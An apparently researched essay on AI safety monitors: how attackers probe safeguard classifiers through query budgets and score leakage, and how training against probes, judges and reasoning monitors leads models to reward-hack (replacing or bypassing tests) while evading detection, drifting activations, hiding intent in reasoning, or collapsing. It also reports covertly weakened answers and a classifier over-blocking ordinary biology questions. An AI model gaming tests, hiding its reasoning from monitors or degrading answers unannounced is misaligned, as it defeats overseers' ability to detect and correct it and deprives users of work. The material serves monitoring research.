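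Suppose an attack takes 800 queries, half of them raise a flag, and the company closes an account after five flags. The attacker then needs 80 accounts, which would discourage most individuals but not a well-funded group. According to *Caliber* (2026), Anthropic reported campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models that used about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. However, queries meant to copy a model can look like ordinary use, whereas someone searching for a monitor's threshold keeps raising flags. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that yes/no verdicts alone can be enough to defeat strong deployed safeguards, but that the attack raises so many flags that companies should look for patterns across many requests.

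The effort of finding an attack also matters less if attackers share what they find, because only the first one has to search. But the company can repair the monitor. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The repair came within three weeks of the model's release, but the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

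Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, so it aims to make successful attacks take a lot of effort and resources. If every available monitor makes errors, the argument for making attacks harder has some merit. Hiding a monitor's output delays attackers, which is useful if the company uses the time to detect them and fix errors. It doesn't delay someone who has stolen the weights. Account limits don't help against a training algorithm either, since the company itself supplies all the queries.

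### Rounding, withholding, noise and query limits

Security guidance generally recommends revealing less. HITRUST, which certifies organizations' information security, requires omitting or rounding confidence figures so that attackers cannot use them for optimization. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, also recommends obscuring confidence, along with limiting the rate of queries. It makes an exception for attackers who can prepare the attack on the same model or a similar one. According to AI News, ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires controls such as rate limiting when a company lets outside customers' programs query its model.

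Rounding hides small improvements. If a change to a request lowers the score by 0.002 and the company shows two decimal places, the displayed score changes only about one time in five. The attacker then has to make larger changes or more attempts. Research on attacks that copy models suggests that rounding is a modest obstacle. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding to two or three decimal places weakened one type of attack, but that attack still worked far better than one using labels alone. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) tested much coarser rounding, which reported every score from 0.5 up to 0.7 as 0.6, and found that it helped somewhat as a defense but was not effective enough.

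Honest users lose little from rounding, because they can still distinguish a borderline case from a clear one. But an attacker can use the same information to learn that an attempt came close.

Withholding the score altogether removes that information. An attacker can still copy a model from labels alone, but *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that this takes far more queries. A blocked user can no longer tell whether the decision was close, and knowing that would help them decide whether to appeal. But a score of 0.83 doesn't show what was wrong with a request. To contest a verdict, a user mainly needs to know which rule the monitor applied and how to reach someone who can review the decision.

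Adding noise to the score makes each reply less reliable, but an attacker can repeat a query and average the replies. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 100 replies reduces it tenfold. *Caliber* proposes a way to choose the amount of noise and proves a lower limit on the number of queries needed to cancel it for a single input. Noise also makes the service worse. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) found that noise protected language classifiers from copying only when it severely degraded their performance.

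For a monitor, the damage depends on where the company adds the noise. If the noise changes the verdict, the same harmless request may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, and the outcome of an appeal depends partly on luck. If the noise changes only the displayed score, the user may see a number that contradicts the verdict.

Query limits restrict how many replies an attacker can collect without changing the replies themselves. A limit on all requests mainly burdens heavy users. A limit on flagged requests is better targeted, but it requires a low false positive rate. Suppose a company closes accounts after five flags, and a developer's program sends 1,000 harmless requests to a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the company has about a 97% chance of closing the developer's account.

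According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic similarly bills users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does this only for biology, attempts to copy the model and frontier AI development, where its false positive rates are lowest. Users still pay when it blocks harmless requests in these areas.

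### What Anthropic tells blocked users

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a response, the program receives a notice of refusal, a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The documented reply contains no score. A 2025 version of the guide described a refusal with no further message. The category gives attackers slightly more information by revealing which type of rule they triggered, but it also gives honest users a reason they can dispute.

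A reason for a block is especially useful because, as Anthropic explains, the classifiers for Fable 5 also check files, search results and other material the model reads. The user may therefore never have typed the text that caused the block.

In June 2026 Anthropic briefly tried a policy that revealed even less than a verdict. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust an answer to be the model's best effort, and the company reversed the policy within about a day. Users who don't know an answer was weakened can't appeal the decision, and they may act on a bad answer.

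*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for using invisible safeguards. Anthropic said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones, it said, could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic had thus substituted secrecy for robustness, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". It decided to send flagged requests visibly to a less capable model instead.

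Anthropic now discloses much about its rules but keeps scores out of its replies. In July 2026 it published lists of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers should block, such as developing malware, and those they should allow, such as debugging. Security professionals whose legitimate work the classifiers interrupt can apply to the company's verification program. A 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic also includes more powerful classifiers that look for attempted attacks offline, so attackers can't learn from an immediate reply.

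None of these disclosures corrects a wrong verdict. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, these changes reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests.

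## A monitor in the loss compared with a monitor in the reward

A company can also hide a monitor's gradient from its own training algorithm by putting the monitor in the reward instead of the loss. In optimization theory this only makes the search less efficient, but in a language model it also affects what training changes, because when the monitor is a probe, its gradient can change the model's activations without changing its text.

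### The two parts of the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y, r(y) the task reward, and s(y) the score that a probe computes from the model's activations on y. With a penalty of weight λ, the goal is to maximize

J = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − λs(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The model's weights affect J in two ways. They determine how likely each response is, and they also determine the activations that the probe reads. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the product rule gives

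∇J = E[(r(y) − λs(y)) · ∇log π(y)] − λ E[∇s(y)].

The part with ∇log π is the policy gradient. It uses the score only as a number that makes a sampled response more or less likely. The other part, ∇s, comes from differentiating the probe. For a linear probe with score w · h, this part moves the activations h against the direction w while the text y stays the same.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits the gradient in the same way. A penalty in the reward keeps only the policy gradient, even if the probe reads the activations of the model being trained. Programmers call this detaching the score. A penalty in the loss uses ∇s, alone or with the policy gradient.

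A toy model shows how much the extra part can matter. Suppose that every response is either an honest solution or a hack, that each starts with a probability of 50%, and that both earn the same task reward. The probe gives honest solutions a score of 0 and hacks a score of 2, and only positive scores incur a penalty. Training can adjust two numbers. One is a, the log-odds of a hack, so a hack has probability p = σ(a). The other is b, which lowers the hack's score to 2 − b without changing any probabilities. Until b reaches 2, the slopes are

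∂J/∂a = −λp(1 − p)(2 − b) and ∂J/∂b = λp.

The policy gradient does not change b, because log π does not depend on b, and it reduces the share of hacks toward zero. The full gradient also raises b, and the penalty disappears once b reaches 2. If a and b change at rates proportional to their slopes, 22% of responses are still hacks at that point, and the share stops falling. If b changes ten times as fast, the share stops at 47%.

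### What happened with image generators

Researchers have tried both routes on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which passes the gradient of a reward model back through these steps to the generator's weights. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each step as an action and uses a policy gradient. DRaFT learned faster, but DDPO needs only the reward's value, so it also works for rewards without a gradient, such as the size of the compressed image file.

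Neither DRaFT nor DDPO prevented reward hacking. Too much training with DRaFT made the images less varied. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a generator to draw a requested number of animals, with a vision-language model as the judge, but the generator learned to draw text resembling the number instead. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025) later used a policy gradient to raise a generator's accuracy on a test of object counts, colors and positions from 63% to 95%, with very little reward hacking. A KL penalty helped preserve the quality and variety of the images.

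DRaFT's speed advantage does not carry over directly to text. In an image generator, the reward's gradient passes through the picture, so following it changes the picture. In a language model, sampling a token interrupts the gradient, so the ∇s part changes how the model represents words it has already written. This can still improve behavior, because the same activations influence which words come next, but training can also lower the score without changing the words.

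### The dispute over indirect pressure

In 2026 safety researchers disagreed about how much protection a detached score offers. Its defenders argued that a penalty in the reward puts no direct pressure on a model to disguise its activations while its text stays the same. Critics replied that reinforcement learning is designed to optimize things without a usable gradient, and would reach the same result more slowly.

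A commenter defended the distinction with an argument about rotation. The layers of a language model read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream. Suppose someone rotates everything the layers write to this vector and reverses the rotation wherever they read from it. Each layer then receives the same input as before, so the model gives every text the same probability. But a probe that still reads the stream along its old direction can now give very different scores. Since log π does not change under the rotation, the policy gradient has no component along the weight changes that produce it, while the gradient through the probe generally does.

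Critics replied that a policy is a neural network, so its activations are as much a part of it as its text. Both do depend on the same weights, so updates that change the text also move the activations, and a reward penalty alone can produce representation drift. But these updates do not target the probe. A policy gradient learns by comparing samples, and with fixed weights the same text always produces the same activations, apart from numerical noise. The algorithm therefore never gets a sample of the same hack with a lower score. Evolution strategies, which Qiu and colleagues used to train large models without backpropagation, would be different because they sample different weights, not only different texts.

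In the toy model, one route removes the hacks and the other leaves many in place. In a real model, however, earlier text can also affect the monitor's score, because the activations at each word depend on everything before it. A response that first presents a shortcut as a sensible design choice may get a lower score when it takes the shortcut. A policy gradient can make such openings more common. Studies of monitor evasion have found that models sometimes learn to write text that a probe wrongly scores as harmless, even when no gradient passes through the probe.

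How common such text can become depends partly on the KL penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reinforcement learning with this penalty moves the model toward its original distribution tilted by the reward. For a fixed reward R, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a hack that the probe misses, and it earns one point more than everything else. At the optimum, such hacks would be more than twice as common as all other responses combined.

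This supports the critics' warning that even a very low miss rate may not be low enough. It also shows that the warning matters less when honest solutions earn as much as undetected hacks. The reward then doesn't favor the hacks, and which solutions become common depends on the original model's tendencies. The RLHF Book adds that training on a model's own samples favors solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. The danger is greatest on tasks where the model can hack but rarely finds an honest solution.

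### Seven conditions and 720 steps

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared a monitor in the loss with a monitor in the reward on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the model on programming problems with a flawed test program. A solution could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by ending the test process early with a success code, or by altering the test report. The instructions described these exploits and told the model not to use them, but training without a monitor made them common.

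Their main monitor, RET, uses a small network to compress the model's activations up to each token into a few numbers, one of which is the hacking score for that token. They compared it with a linear probe and with a difference-of-means score, which measures activations along the line from the average honest example to the average hacking example. They trained all the monitors on the original model's activations for text written by another model, then kept the monitors fixed.

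With the monitor in the reward, each token with a RET score above 0.5 received a 4-point penalty. A response with at least 20 tokens above 0.7 also lost the 4 points awarded for passing the tests. With the monitor in the loss, the penalty also applied only to tokens above a cutoff, but it grew smoothly with the monitor's raw score, and its gradient passed through the monitor into the model. This penalty left the rewards unchanged, so it used only the ∇s part of the gradient. Each of the seven conditions ran for 720 steps with three random seeds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then had the trained models read 278 known hacking responses and 275 others to test whether the monitors still flagged hacking.

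| Monitor | Where it acted | Hacking during training | Alarms on known hacks at step 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Common | Not applicable |
| RET | Reward | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Linear probe | Reward | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| RET | Loss | Low for about 300 steps, later returned in all three runs | None |
| RET with a linear output | Loss | Near zero in two runs, returned in the third | None |
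| Linear probe | Loss | Not suppressed by the end in any run | None |
| Difference of means | Loss | Not suppressed by the end in any run | None |

They also tried the difference-of-means score in the reward, but stopped the run at step 90 because the reward had fallen to zero. That monitor also flagged ordinary text, so detaching a score doesn't help if the monitor is poor to begin with.

A shorter experiment would have made the RET loss penalties look much better. The silent alarms are also a problem in the two runs where hacking stayed near zero, because the company would no longer notice if hacking came back.

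The monitors' scores may still have contained the information needed to detect hacks, though. After training with RET in the loss, RET's scores still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993. The penalty stopped acting on a token once its score fell to 0.5, and the alarm was raised only if 20 tokens scored above 0.7. So a hack whose tokens all score 0.4 incurs no penalty and raises no alarm, even if honest tokens score lower. A new threshold might restore the alarm, but the developer would need labeled examples to set it.

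This comparison favors the reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the reward used fixed penalties at a threshold while the loss used a graded penalty. The researchers also tried only one weight for each loss penalty, chosen to roughly match the size of the ordinary training gradient. A different weight might have worked better.

The experiment is also too short to test the critics' warning about rare failures. Each run sampled 46,080 responses, 64 per step. If one in 10,000 responses were initially a hack that the monitor missed, a run would contain about five of them at that rate. The hypothetical run of 16 million responses considered earlier would contain about 1,600.

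### The same score with and without its gradient

Fel and colleagues come closer to isolating the gradient's effect. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model could find the target honestly, by learning that it was always the lowest number in a stated range, or it could open a file it had been instructed not to read. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

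The researchers then subtracted a graded probe score from the reward, either with the score detached or with its gradient also passing into the model. Both versions nearly eliminated the forbidden behavior within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of problems honestly. The detached version was not noticeably slower, although the critics had expected it to be.

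With the gradient, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 98% to 57% by update 150, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the gradient, it stayed at 87% to 90%. In every case, a new linear probe trained on the updated model reached 97% to 98%. The model still represented the forbidden action in a form that a linear probe could read, but the original probe no longer matched that representation.

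In a second set of experiments, Fel and colleagues studied harmful answers from Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B with most of its refusals removed. They used the per-token penalty from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and backpropagated it through the probe. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. When they used the same probe as a reward instead, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

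They also started from a loss that acted only through the probabilities of the model's words, and added a penalty on the model's activations. This addition alone lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These experiments used one seed per setting, but their results agree with the three-seed result on arithmetic. After 400 updates through the probe on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.30, so the probe usually scored harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones.

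Wehner and Fritz (2025) earlier found a similar but weaker pattern in Gemma-3-1B, a small model, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. One of their methods used a probe to choose the most and least toxic of five responses to each prompt, then trained the model on these preferences. The other trained the model on toxic comments with the probe's output in the loss.

| Method | Toxic responses before | Toxic responses after | Training probe's AUROC after |
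|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 23% | 14% | 0.977 |
| Toxic comments, no probe | 22% | 38% | 0.974 |
| Toxic comments, probes in the loss | 22% | 35% | 0.942 to 0.958 |

The probe in the loss became somewhat less accurate, while the probe that chose preferences stayed accurate. But the two methods used different training data, so their toxicity rates are weak evidence about which method works better. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses.

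More surprisingly, training that never uses a probe can also make a model harder to probe. Preferences chosen by an ordinary text classifier reduced toxic responses to 11%, but newly trained probes then reached an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training on one probe's preferences. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe encourage the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This explanation is speculative because there was only one run and few toxic responses were left to detect.

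### Scoring with a frozen copy

A developer can go beyond detaching the score by computing it on a different model. The model in training generates a response, a frozen copy of the original model processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text. Changing the trained model's weights does not change the score of a given response, so even the full gradient has no ∇s part.

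Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false and prompts the model to retract or correct them. A second set, run on the frozen copy, rewards good retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked the claims with web search.

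The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the monitor and corrections in place, so the 58% figure mostly doesn't measure the effect of training against a probe.

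The model does not seem to have gained its score by fooling the probes. Gemini judged the final answers using web search, and the trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6). The reward probes also chose equally good corrections when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so its grading could miss errors that it shares with them. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing beyond the 360 training steps might change the result.

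A frozen copy keeps the trained model's activations from drifting until the reward no longer measures the behavior, but the model can still find text that the copy scores wrongly. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying the probe's reward by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to penalize harmfulness without such ratings, long training produced moralizing passages and repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were not useful.

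Freezing the copy also added little to detaching the score in the harmfulness experiments. At the selected checkpoints, a detached score from the trained model reduced harmful answers about as much as a score from the frozen copy, and the original probe had the same AUROC with either method. On chess puzzles, which they had never trained on, the arithmetic models solved 71% honestly with the frozen reader and 48% to 60% without it. However, that reader was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, which may explain the difference.

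The trained model's own activations also have an advantage over a frozen copy's. A probe is useful partly because it can detect what the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the writer knows a statement is false. A frozen copy has to infer this from the text. If the trained model has learned facts or techniques that the original lacks, a probe on the copy may miss the problem.

### Penalties on written reasoning

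The protection that a detached score gives to activations does not extend to a model's written reasoning. If the model writes reasoning c and then an answer a, the policy gradient contains

∇log π(c, a) = ∇log π(c) + ∇log π(a | c).

When a monitor penalizes a model's reasoning, the policy gradient makes the words in that reasoning less likely, along with the answer that follows. If the model can take the same shortcut after writing something neutral, it avoids the penalty and keeps the task reward. Training therefore directly changes the text that the monitor uses as evidence.

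Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalized it when another language model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough training, the model stopped writing about its intention to cheat but still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor read the reasoning as text, so no gradient passed through it.

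Google later made a similar observation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts unintentionally covered the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

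If the 26% increase applies to all hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty would then have made the reasoning much less informative without reducing hacking.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, but a similar run without access to the reasoning supports Google's explanation. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

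## Proportional penalties, threshold penalties and discarded samples compared

A developer who includes a monitor in the reward must decide how its score should change that reward. Wong and colleagues compared proportional penalties, threshold penalties and screening on the programming problems where Qwen3-4B learns to replace the evaluator's tests.

### Three forms of one monitor

Each training run used GRPO for 400 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 102,400 responses in all. The KL penalty was small (β = 0.001), and the model answered without written reasoning. Wong and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions.

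They trained their probe on examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance, none of them about programming. They gave their main judge, Qwen3 235B, a description of the evaluator but no hint of the loophole. At a cutoff of 3 out of 10, the judge caught 67% of hacks on held-out problems and flagged 3.5% of other responses.

Let r be the task reward, s the monitor's score on a scale from 0 to 1, τ the threshold and w a weight. Passing the tests is worth 3 points, so the three forms are:

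- Proportional penalty: the reward becomes r − 3ws.
- Threshold penalty: the reward becomes r − 3w if s is above τ, and stays at r otherwise.
- Screening: responses above τ drop out of the comparison within the group, although the KL penalty still applies to them.

For the probe, τ is normally 0.48, the threshold meant to give 5% false positives. The judge's cutoff was so low that a proportional penalty based on its raw scores would have been weak. Wong and colleagues therefore rescaled the judge's scores so that a score at the cutoff counted as 0.5.

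The table applies the three forms to four hypothetical responses to one prompt, with w = 1 and τ = 0.48.

| Response | Task reward | Score | Advantage, proportional | Advantage, threshold | Advantage, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | −0.58 | 0 |
| First wrong attempt | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Second wrong attempt | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.25 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

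The threshold penalty gives the hack the same reward as a wrong answer. The proportional penalty lowers the hack's reward by only 1.8 points, so training still reinforces it. It also discourages the second wrong attempt twice as strongly as the first, although both are honest and the monitor flags neither.

### How much the monitor counts

To compare such different arrangements, Wong and colleagues defined monitor reward dominance, which is the average over the first 20 steps of

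|r_monitor| / (|r_format| + |r_correct|).

r_monitor is the penalty, r_format is the half point for code that compiles, and r_correct is the 3 points for passing the tests. Dominance was measured early because hacking had not yet emerged. A model that always writes valid code and solves 20% of problems earns 1.1 points on average. If a threshold penalty of 3 points applies to 10% of its responses, the average penalty is 0.3 points and the dominance is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. A proportional penalty with an average monitor score of 0.3 subtracts an average of 0.9 points, for a dominance of about 0.82.

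Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's weight (0.5, 1 or 2) and threshold as well as its form. Higher dominance correlated with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed (r = −0.65). When the weight was low or the threshold rarely raised a flag, the model learned the hack despite occasional penalties, without having to evade the monitor first.

For probes, higher dominance also correlated with more representation drift (r = −0.24). The sign is negative because drift is negative when the trained model's activations give the same text a lower score. The correlation is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. There is little evidence either way for judges, because their dominance never exceeded 0.15.

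These correlations don't isolate the effect of smoothness. A proportional penalty usually subtracts more points in total than a threshold penalty of the same weight, as in the example above, so any difference in their results could come from the total subtracted or from the shape of the penalty.

### Drift under a penalty in the reward

The activations drifted even though no gradient passed through the probe in any of these runs. With the standard threshold penalty, the average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). This is a separate measurement from the correlation above, which happens to have the same value. The model first learned to write hacks that the probe would have misread even with the original model's activations. The activations drifted only after hacking had become common, so a developer who examined only the finished model would have missed this order.

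The drift was largest at layer 22, where the probe read the activations. It was smaller at layer 18, absent at layer 9, and slightly in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. This pattern suggests that the penalty caused the drift, since a general side effect of training would probably have been more even across layers. The policy gradient may strengthen whatever internal states make low-scoring responses likely, including some that the probe reads. The probe of Fel and colleagues also lost some accuracy, even with a detached score.

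Drift can also appear in a run that looks like a complete success. In one run by Wong and colleagues with a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of responses. All of these were false alarms, because the model never began to hack. Over 400 steps, the flags fell almost to zero as the activations drifted by about −0.2. When tested on stored examples of hacks, the probe caught 89% before the run and 48% afterward.

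The penalties on honest responses had trained the model to look less suspicious in general. A developer would have seen no hacks and hardly any flags, and had no reason to suspect that the probe now missed half of all hacks. This was a single run, but a probe trained on hacks from the same programming environment gave similar results on seven new seeds. It largely suppressed hacking, while drift averaged −0.32.

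### Why some models stopped trying

At double weight, 40% of the runs with a proportional probe penalty degenerated, meaning that the model solved fewer than half as many problems as it did before training and did not hack instead. It returned blank or garbled text, or code that made no attempt at the problem.

The cause lies in how GRPO treats problems that the model cannot solve. If all the responses in a group compile but fail the tests, each earns 0.5 − 3ws, and the advantage of response i is

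A_i = −(s_i − mean(s)) / std(s).

The penalty's weight cancels, so however small the penalty is, the model learns only from the monitor's score on that prompt. A group with scores between 0.05 and 0.06 produces advantages as large as one with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A threshold penalty affects such a group only if the monitor flags some of the responses and not others.

The penalty's weight matters when some responses are correct. At double weight, the largest penalty is 6 points, twice the reward for passing the tests. A correct solution with a score of 0.6 gets −0.1 points, while a trivial program with a score of 0.03 gets 0.32. From the start of these runs, the average penalty was about as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the task had little influence on what the model learned.

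In a typical case, the monitor penalized most of a model's responses for about 250 steps. Then a few empty responses went unpenalized and ranked highest in their groups, and the model soon produced only empty responses. Drift in the collapsed probe runs averaged −0.62, more than twice the usual amount, so Wong and colleagues treat degeneration as a form of evasion.

Degeneration occurred in only 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those 12 involved partial credit for passing some of the tests. The 40% figure therefore represents about four runs, which suggests that a heavy proportional penalty is risky but is too few to estimate the risk.

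Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to avoid rewarding low scores for their own sake. Their method penalizes only responses that score above the group's average, in proportion to the excess. A response can still gain by moving from above the average to below it, but gains nothing by going lower.

### Why screening failed even with perfect labels

Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift, but models still learned hacks that the probe misclassified. Screening with judges did not help. Screening failed in four of ten seeds even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack from training.

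They had defined a hack as a response that replaces the tests and passes them without solving the problem. A response that replaces the tests therefore stays in training if it also contains a correct solution, or if its solution fails even the replacement tests. In the runs that failed, such responses became increasingly common, and full hacks became common along with them.

For example, suppose a model replaces the tests in 100 of 200 responses and solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces them. Of the 80 wrong solutions with replaced tests, 60 pass and 20 fail.

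| Responses | Kept by screening | Correct among those kept | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests left alone | 100 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Tests replaced | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

Screening removes most of the failures among responses that replace the tests. Replacing the tests therefore appears to improve the solution, and training reinforces the habit. A threshold penalty would have kept the 60 hacks in the comparison at half a point each, and responses that replace the tests and those that don't would both have averaged 1.1.

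Wong and colleagues similarly conclude that without a penalty, the model never learns that replacing the tests is bad. They recommend a screening threshold low enough to also remove most failed attempts at hacking.

Supervised training can have a similar problem. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes models trained on answers written under a prompt that encouraged hacking. The researchers removed the hacks and the prompt before training, but GPT-4o still hacked more after training. About a third of the remaining examples contained reasoning about how to pass the tests. Hacking fell in GPT-4.1, which had hacked often before training, so the effect depends on how much a model already hacks.

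### When hacking pays

Some penalties failed for a simpler reason than evasion: hacking still earned more than honest work. Wong and colleagues made this calculation for a simulated monitor that knows the true labels but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. With a penalty of 3 points, a hack earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, so its expected reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

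When the model started hacking, it was solving about 35% of problems honestly. The average reward for an honest attempt was then 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, which was higher than the reward for hacking. The last term is the reward lost to false alarms.

The same reasoning works for any threshold penalty. If the model solves a share q of problems, honest attempts earn more than hacks when

w × (TPR − FPR) > 1 − q,

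where TPR and FPR are the monitor's true and false positive rates. The table gives the weight at which hacking stops paying, assuming that every hack succeeds and that the monitor's error rates don't change.

| Monitor | TPR − FPR | Weight needed if q = 20% | Weight needed if q = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.85 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Probe, threshold 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Probe, threshold 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
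| Qwen3 235B judge | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

At the start of training, when the model solved about 20% of problems, a weight of 1 was too low for every real monitor in the table. That helps explain why most runs with the standard penalty still hacked, and why stronger penalties worked better. But a heavier weight makes false alarms more harmful and, with a proportional penalty, makes degeneration more likely.

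Easier problems raise q instead. When Wong and colleagues used a problem set of which the model initially solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the standard set. Hacking is always rewarded without a monitor, so the other runs probably ended without hacking because the model improved at the task before it discovered the hack. Wu and Tang found a similar effect in two other small models. When they limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models turned to hacking sooner.

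### Random and systematic errors

In the table, the probe at its standard threshold and the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy start out almost equal, and the judge starts out well ahead of both. Yet the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real ones.

The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the model could not learn which hacks would escape. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy that misses a hack once will still catch the same hack nine times out of ten. A real monitor tends to miss the same kind of hack every time. Once the model samples a hack that escapes, training makes that kind more common and the monitor's true positive rate falls. If the rate falls to 10%, a hack earns 3.2 points, up from 2.0 when the probe caught half of the hacks.

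The Qwen3 235B judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three seeds trained against it. The model had learned to surround its hacks with explanations and other material that made them look like ordinary work. On the same responses, accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training, so replacing a judge after training may not reveal what the model has learned to hide. Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would work best. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate on test data, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, while those trained against Qwen3 solved 12.7%.

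In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, given whether the answer is correct, it doesn't depend on the problem or the response, and systematic otherwise. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier, a program that checks answers, and planted errors in it. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting any answer that contained a particular word was far more harmful. With one such word, accuracy stopped improving early, and with another it fell almost to zero, even though the model had rarely used the word at first.

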